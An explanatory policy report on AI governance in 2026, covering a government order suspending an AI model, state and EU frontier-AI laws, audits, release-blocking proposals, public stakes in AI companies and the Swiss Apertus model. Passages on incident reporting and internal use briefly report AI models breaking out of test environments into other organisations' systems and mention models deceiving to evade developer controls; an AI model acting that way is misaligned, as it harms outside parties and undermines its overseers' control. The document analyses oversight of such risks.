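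A private letter makes more sense for chips, where it may concern one seller and a few buyers. Some secrecy was reasonable here, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, but that does not explain why Commerce kept its legal reasoning and its conditions for lifting the order secret. Other developers had to guess what would trigger another order. One person familiar with the case called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were.

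Businesses that had built Fable into their systems lost access to it in the middle of tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that they usually had no contractual remedy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that could call the models and every foreign employee or contractor who could use them. Even an American company with no customers abroad might have to do this.

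The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and nothing in the record suggests that it was. Whatever the intent, a hospital in Lyon would still have lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it the GPS signal, even though it had never done so.

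There was no clear way to appeal. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts export-control decisions from the statutes that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win. It can also appeal within the Commerce Department to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the under secretary's superior had signed this letter.

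Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying that the loss of Fable threatened its business. According to Rasser, Legion argued that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of this importance, a principle central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. Officials could therefore send a similar letter to another developer without finding out whether the first was legal.

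Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block models. On the day of the shutdown, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had written that such a power needs protection against political favouritism, a reasonable concern for a company whose dispute with the Pentagon was still in court. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing Fable voluntarily. That may be true, but it leaves public safety dependent on a company's cooperation and the company dependent on officials' goodwill. An "is informed" letter requires neither written reasons nor court review. A statute could let an order take effect immediately but lapse unless both follow within days.

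## Laws and agreements on testing, auditing and releasing models

The Commerce Department improvised its order against Fable after the model was on sale. Governments have also made general rules that set in advance what every large developer must publish and who may examine its models. The strictest proposals would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Most rules now in force only require developers to provide information, and developers still decide whether to release their models.

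### Publishing safety plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the free-market think tank AEI.

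Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and a weak one is legal. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own or misleads the public about its risks. For comparison, Anthropic spends about $1 million on computing every 15 minutes. The attorney general cannot use SB 53 to stop a model, even if its published assessment is alarming.

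The European Union's AI Act requires more information and gives the regulator more power. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the model, and must publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

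These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider needs no approval to release a model in Europe, but the Commission can later require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

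The American threshold may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models had crossed the threshold, but duties that apply to individual frontier models would not cover the models below it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, used the same threshold, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should catch more of these models, but any fixed number will go out of date as long as developers keep learning to train better models with less computing.

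### Reporting incidents

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most leading developers have signed the code, though Meta refused.

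How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. They also cover a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, which an early congressional draft left out.

Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no known injury. California would probably have required a report only if the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but another company would have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting it.

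A state that receives an incident report can do little with it. In California, the office that receives the reports will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, and the attorney general can penalise a company that fails to file a required report. The European Commission, by contrast, can respond to a serious incident by testing the model and can have it recalled.

### Outside audits and the White House accord

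After a summer of such incidents, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways
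- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing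 their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

The accord creates no legal duties. Audit reports go to the company's own board, and the accord gives officials no power to act on a bad report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of its practices.

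Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings. If this is true, people at OpenAI had noticed the problem, but nobody made the managers act. The board committee is the part of the accord that might help with this, but it has the least strict deadline.

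Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large frontier developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would let evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

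Evidence from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this worry. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common pool, and other inspectors re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditors. A regulator could instead assign them at random and pay them from a levy on developers.

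Pollution auditors can compare a reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors often have no such limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and objected that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Auditors can still usefully check whether a company followed its own procedures, but they cannot yet certify that a frontier model is safe.

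Costly rules can also protect large companies by keeping smaller rivals out. The July FRONTIER Act tied its duties to spending, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, presents as a way to spare smaller innovators. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the annual audit would apply to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. Even if each audit cost $5 million, three would total at most 1.5% of that spending. The objection therefore seems weak for audits, but it is stronger for rules that require approval, because a newcomer could lose months of sales while established companies kept selling models regulators had already cleared.

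### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for the government to test models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would not be covered.

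The order sets no consequence for a bad test result, and it states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. But the Fable order, which came ten days after Trump signed this one, showed that officials may have another way to stop a model they dislike, which makes the voluntary test hard to decline.

Officials have kept the details of the framework secret. On 9 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish it. They argued that a process shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could let the largest ones shape the rules in their favour. The test questions need some secrecy, because developers could otherwise train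 their models to pass. It is much harder to see why the timetable and the grounds for objecting to a release should be secret.

### Who can stop a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law yet. Anthropic's draft would also involve Commerce but leave the decision to block a model to a court. China already requires companies to file public AI services with the state before launch.

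| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government, through Commerce | That the model is dangerous, though no binding federal safety standards define this |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | The government, by withholding approval | None at first: the developer has to obtain approval before release |
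| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | An imminent catastrophic risk, which the court judges without deferring to Commerce |

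The proposals differ most when test results are inconclusive, which will happen often while testing methods are immature. The MONITOR Act would presumably require the developer to delay release, whereas Anthropic's draft would allow release because the Commerce Department would bear the burden of proof.

If delaying a model would cost its developer and users $10 billion but prevent a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion, blocking the model is worthwhile when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. A court that required proof of an imminent catastrophe would probably allow the release at 1%, and perhaps at 10%. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. This is slightly unfair, since Commerce's whole petition would be about the harm of failing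 to block the model. But the draft still favours release, even when the expected damage is much larger than the cost of waiting.

Anthropic has understandable reasons for preferring a judge. In less than four months, one department labelled it a supply chain risk and another shut down its newest models by private letter. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company worries more about rules being enforced against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. An official with a veto could use it to punish a critic. Under a licensing system, the official could keep a model off the market by doing nothing, without making an accusation. Requiring each decision by a deadline, with written reasons, would make this harder.

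Government officials may also be bad at judging models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could build expertise, although the government would have to compete for them with some of the world's best-paying employers. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts avoid much of this problem by relying on independent organisations, but these could become too close to the companies they examine.

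Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. The Secretary could use them only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft would override the California, New York and Illinois laws and keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators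 or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic has since called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will revise it.

### Models used only inside companies

A rule that applies at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during development. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from Anthropic's test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. No customer was using the models at the time.

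A veto on release could encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. A developer denied a licence could still use the model to write code and help design its successor. It would lose revenue but might gain a lead over competitors, and the public would know less about what the model could do.

California's law partly covers internal use. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use themselves, and must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months. The office cannot order a company to stop using a model. The EU's Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so most of the Act's duties may not apply to a model that is never put on the market. The White House accord covers training as well as deployment, but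 it is voluntary.

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would provide for this and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's draft also covers automated research and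 models that escape containment, and Hashim considers it better than the July FRONTIER Act on these points.

Such rules need a clear trigger, and release provides one more easily than internal use does because it has a date. Inside a company, researchers try many versions of a model during training, and its use can spread gradually from a few people to the whole staff. Inspecting every version would be impractical. A better trigger might be the first time a company lets a model act on the open internet or do a large share of the work on the next model. Nobody outside the company can see when this happens, so enforcement would depend on evaluators who work inside it or on employees willing to report it.

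## Governments as shareholders in AI companies

A government with enough shares in an AI company could put its own people on the board, where they could find out what the company is doing with a model long before release. In 2026 President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders all suggested that the American public should own part of the country's AI companies. Their plans differ mainly in how much money and how much power the shares would bring.

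### Money and votes

An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Companies can also issue shares that carry only one of these, such as Anthropic's special voting shares.

If the US government received 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 for each of the country's 342 million residents. To pay this out, the government would have to sell the shares, which it could do only once. If it instead paid out 5% of their value each year, each resident would get about $7 annually. A non-voting stake would give the government no say over the company's models. Even a voting stake of this size would give it little influence. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined, and at OpenAI the nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

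A government can also hold a vote without a claim on profits. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of Sanders's plan, mentions the "golden share" that the Trump administration obtained in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. The share lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, but gives the government no profits. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration used it in September 2025 to keep an Illinois plant running. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto releases.

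### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing, but had not yet received. Intel's announcement set out the main terms:

- The government gets no seat on the board and no special right to information.
- It votes as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.
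- It may buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's holding in its own manufacturing business falls below 51%.

The government also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grants to Intel. It thereby gave up some of its contractual power over the company in exchange for votes that it had mostly promised to cast with management.

The deal has gone very well financially. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. At that price, the government's stake would be worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks in general also rose, so it is hard to say whether state ownership helped Intel. But taxpayers would have received none of the gain if the government had given Intel the grants without taking shares.

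The government could also put pressure on Intel in a way that an ordinary investor cannot. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and he dropped the demand after they met. The government then paid about 17% less than the market price for its shares.

American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies in which the US administration has taken direct stakes. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable grants that the government could convert into equity, so it would have to buy their shares at very high prices, accept them as a gift or take them by law.

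### Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of a public stake with the Trump administration in 2025. In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. On 5 June Trump told reporters that "the American public essentially becomes a partner" under some of the ideas he was considering. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%.

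Trump's advisers disagreed about where to put the shares. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in investment accounts for children called Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned investment fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly. As of mid-June, Trump had still not held the meeting with company leaders that he had promised.

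On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. That is about $125 per US resident. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as still "conceptual". The reports do not say whether the shares would carry voting rights.

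Anthropic favours sharing the gains from AI but has not offered the government a stake in the company. A source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed one. Anthropic's policy papers have mentioned national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and capital accounts that would give priority to people whose jobs AI threatens. Amodei has also suggested funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

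None of this appears to have led to a transfer of shares by early December 2026. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September deals with controls and audits, and neither of the special voting shares described in Anthropic's October filing belongs to the government.

| Proposal | Stake | Votes | How the government would get it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
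| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary agreements | No agreed plan is public |
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading developer | Not specified | Donation, probably with an act of Congress | No transfer announced |
| Sanders | 50% of every class of shares | Full votes and board seats | A tax that companies pay in new shares | Not passed; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |

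### Half of every company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment in them, or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until it held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, including employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

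A new seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of both houses of Congress. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. These representatives could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit.

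Half of the votes is just short of a majority, but the government would usually win because many small shareholders do not vote. The requirement to hand over half of every class of shares matters even more, because it covers the special shares that keep founders and trusts in control. Read literally, it would make Anthropic issue a second copy of the share its trust uses to elect most of the board. The trust and the government would then have to agree on those directors.

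*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay more than $1,000 per person each year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each resident. But half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth only about $0.9 trillion at their spring valuations. Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and the AI businesses of the cloud companies.

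It is much less clear where the cash would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to give the government $350 billion a year they would have to pay other shareholders $350 billion too. The total would be almost as much as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together expect to spend on buildings and hardware in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Payments of $1,000 therefore seem unlikely in the early years, unless companies invest far less.

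The American Action Forum mainly objects that one owner with the same goals in every boardroom would weaken competition. The Forum overstates the legal problem, since large index funds legally own shares in many competing companies, but those funds do not put representatives on rival boards. The bill tries to address the risk to competition by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate competitors' behavior.

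That ban could defeat one of Sanders's aims, which is to let the public slow AI down. If the commission slowed only one developer, its rivals would take the lead, but slowing all of them would arguably be coordinating competitors. The bill would need an exception for safety decisions, or Congress would have to impose the slowdown by ordinary law.

### The Gulf states' shares

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already own parts of American AI developers. The UAE invests mainly through MGX, which Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AI Fire's *OpenAI public stake talks put AI boom in Washington's hands* lists MGX among the backers of OpenAI's latest funding round. Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired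 xAI in February 2026. Humain's xAI shares then became SpaceX shares.

The investors have published little about the size of these stakes or the rights attached to them. They almost certainly cannot control a board, because OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's trust and founders, and Elon Musk at SpaceX hold the decisive votes. Foreign investors also have a legal reason to stay passive. CFIUS, a US federal committee, can review even a minority investment in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to non-public technical information.

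Investors without votes may still have influence. In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national security grounds, CNBC reported, although a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of its shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By July 2025 Amodei had decided to seek Gulf investment directly. In a memo to staff that WIRED obtained, he wrote that he wanted purely financial investments, but worried that the prospect of more money in later rounds would give the investors some soft power. The concern is plausible for any developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year. No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed a decision about a model.

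The two states have also obtained data centres and chips. G42 is building the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a one-gigawatt section. Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, which makes Humain both a part-owner of xAI and its supplier, as Amazon is for Anthropic. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

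The US government issues the export licences for these chips, so owning part of OpenAI does not entitle the UAE to them. But investment was part of the wider bargain, in which the UAE promised in 2025 to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would get at home. The data centres in the Gulf may give the Gulf states more leverage than their shares do. A host government can cut off a site's power or change the rules for it, though the United States can refuse further chips.

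Ownership and state power are closely linked in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42.

### Owner, regulator and customer

The argument for a public stake is that AI may move a large share of national income from workers to shareholders, and many households own few shares or none. Sanders adds that companies trained their models on the work of millions of people without paying them. Taxes could also share the gains, and Axios quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." But a company can be worth almost $1 trillion and pay little tax on profits because it has made hardly any. If the public owned shares, it would gain from a rise in the company's value before the profits arrive. To get cash, it would have to sell shares or wait for dividends, which Will Rinehart of the think tank AEI told Semafor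 he did not expect "for a very long time".

The US government would, however, own part of companies whose products it buys and can order off the market. OpenAI's 5% offer became public about a week after the company delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* describes it as a hedge against something like Sanders's bill. OpenAI may also sincerely want to share the gains, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive matters.

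A stake in only one developer would give officials a reason to favour it over its rivals, for example when they award contracts or decide how quickly to clear a model. Equal stakes in all developers, as OpenAI proposes, would largely remove this problem, but officials would still have an incentive to be lenient with the whole industry. If blocking a dangerous model lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion.

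However, the government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes their profits. Federal corporate tax takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit, and a 5% stake would give the government a claim to about $4 of the remaining $79. A small stake therefore makes an existing conflict of interest somewhat worse. The political effect may be out of proportion to these amounts, because the public can see a listed company's share price fall on the day a regulator acts.

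Offshore oil provides some evidence that conflicts between a government's financial interest in an industry and its duty to regulate it can be dangerous. Until 2010, one US agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers, a presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety, and the government split it up. Norway separates the two roles. Its trade ministry manages the state's two-thirds holding in the oil company Equinor, while the energy ministry and a separate safety authority regulate the industry.

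The Trump administration has combined the roles of shareholder and regulator. Lutnick negotiated several of the government's company stakes and also signed the order against Anthropic's Fable. If his Commerce Department also ran the fund, he could be judging a release from which the public fund would profit. Sanders's commission would be separate from the Commerce Department, and the president could remove its members only for cause, though the Supreme Court has weakened such protections in recent years. Bessent's plan to put the shares in individual accounts could keep the government from voting them.

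Under either plan, voters would still have their own financial interest in high share prices. In 1999 Alaska's government asked residents whether it could use some of the Permanent Fund's earnings for public services, and about 83% voted no. A payment of $7 a year is probably too small to make anyone oppose a safety rule, but $1,000 might be enough.

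## Models and computing built by public bodies

A government can build its own model or data centre instead of regulating AI companies or buying their shares. A public option is a service, such as a public university, that a public body offers alongside private ones. Nobody has to use it, but private sellers have to offer something better or cheaper to compete with it. In the 1930s the US government built the Tennessee Valley Authority's power plants partly as a "yardstick" for what electricity should cost.

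In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator), Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to own data centres, train models on them and hire the staff to run both. They would also regulate private AI companies like utilities, for example by separating cloud companies from model developers and requiring both to serve all customers on equal terms. Switzerland has tried publicly run computing and model training on a small scale.

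### Who built Apertus and what it cost

In December 2023 ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, started the Swiss AI Initiative. Professors from both sit on its steering committee, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) has an observer there. In September 2025 the three institutions released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

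According to EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's *Apertus* (2025), CSCS gave more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on its Alps supercomputer for Apertus and other models. The paper also lists the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, and the telecoms company Swisscom as funders. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* puts the board's contribution to the whole initiative at 20 million Swiss francs (about $25 million) for 2025–2028.

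Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter model used up to 4,096 of them and took about 6 million GPU hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU hour, that would cost $12–18 million, not counting salaries, experiments and failed runs.

The team estimates that the training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token (piece of a word) in the training data, gives 6.3 × 10^24 for 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The team's estimate is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fifteenth of California's threshold for frontier models. At the same efficiency, a run at California's threshold would occupy all of Alps for about 11 months.

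By comparison, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The ETH Board's four-year grant would cover less than six hours of that spending. But the size of the training run accounts for only part of the gap, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 also took fewer than 10^26 operations. Private developers spend heavily on experiments, data and further training after the main run, and they keep what they learn secret.

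### Data rules and openness

The Apertus team trained only on openly available data. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists which pages automated programs may copy. The team checked these files in January 2025 and removed the pages of sites that had opted out of AI training, even from copies others had collected years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. To stop the model from memorising documents, the training method skips some tokens when it adjusts the weights, so the model is never trained on a passage in full. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this worked even for texts repeated 128 times in training.

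The training data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English.

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but not the training data. The Apertus team also published its code, scripts for rebuilding the dataset, tests and intermediate versions of the model, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders can therefore check whether the team followed its own data rules, which they cannot do for the developers of ChatGPT or Claude.

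If someone asks the Swiss AI Initiative to delete their personal data, the team can change its filters and release new weights, but it cannot correct copies that users have already downloaded. In *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team strongly advises users to download new weights every six months.

### How good Apertus is

The team compared the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model with other models that anyone can download, but not with private ones. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Ai2, is fully open like Apertus. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are older open-weight models of about the same size. The scores are percentages from the report by Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

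| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Knowledge about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Harder maths problems | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

Apertus did well among fully open models, especially across languages, but Llama did better on factual knowledge, even about Switzerland. The gap was widest in maths and programming, partly because the team had not yet used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind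 the best American models.

Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio, follows instructions better and can optionally reason before it answers. The best public comparison with a private model comes from Liip (2026), a digital agency that runs a chatbot answering questions about the city of Zurich. One version of the chatbot uses Apertus 1.5, and the other uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. An automatic system rated 59% of the Apertus answers as good, against 87% for Luna. The figure for the first Apertus was 40%.

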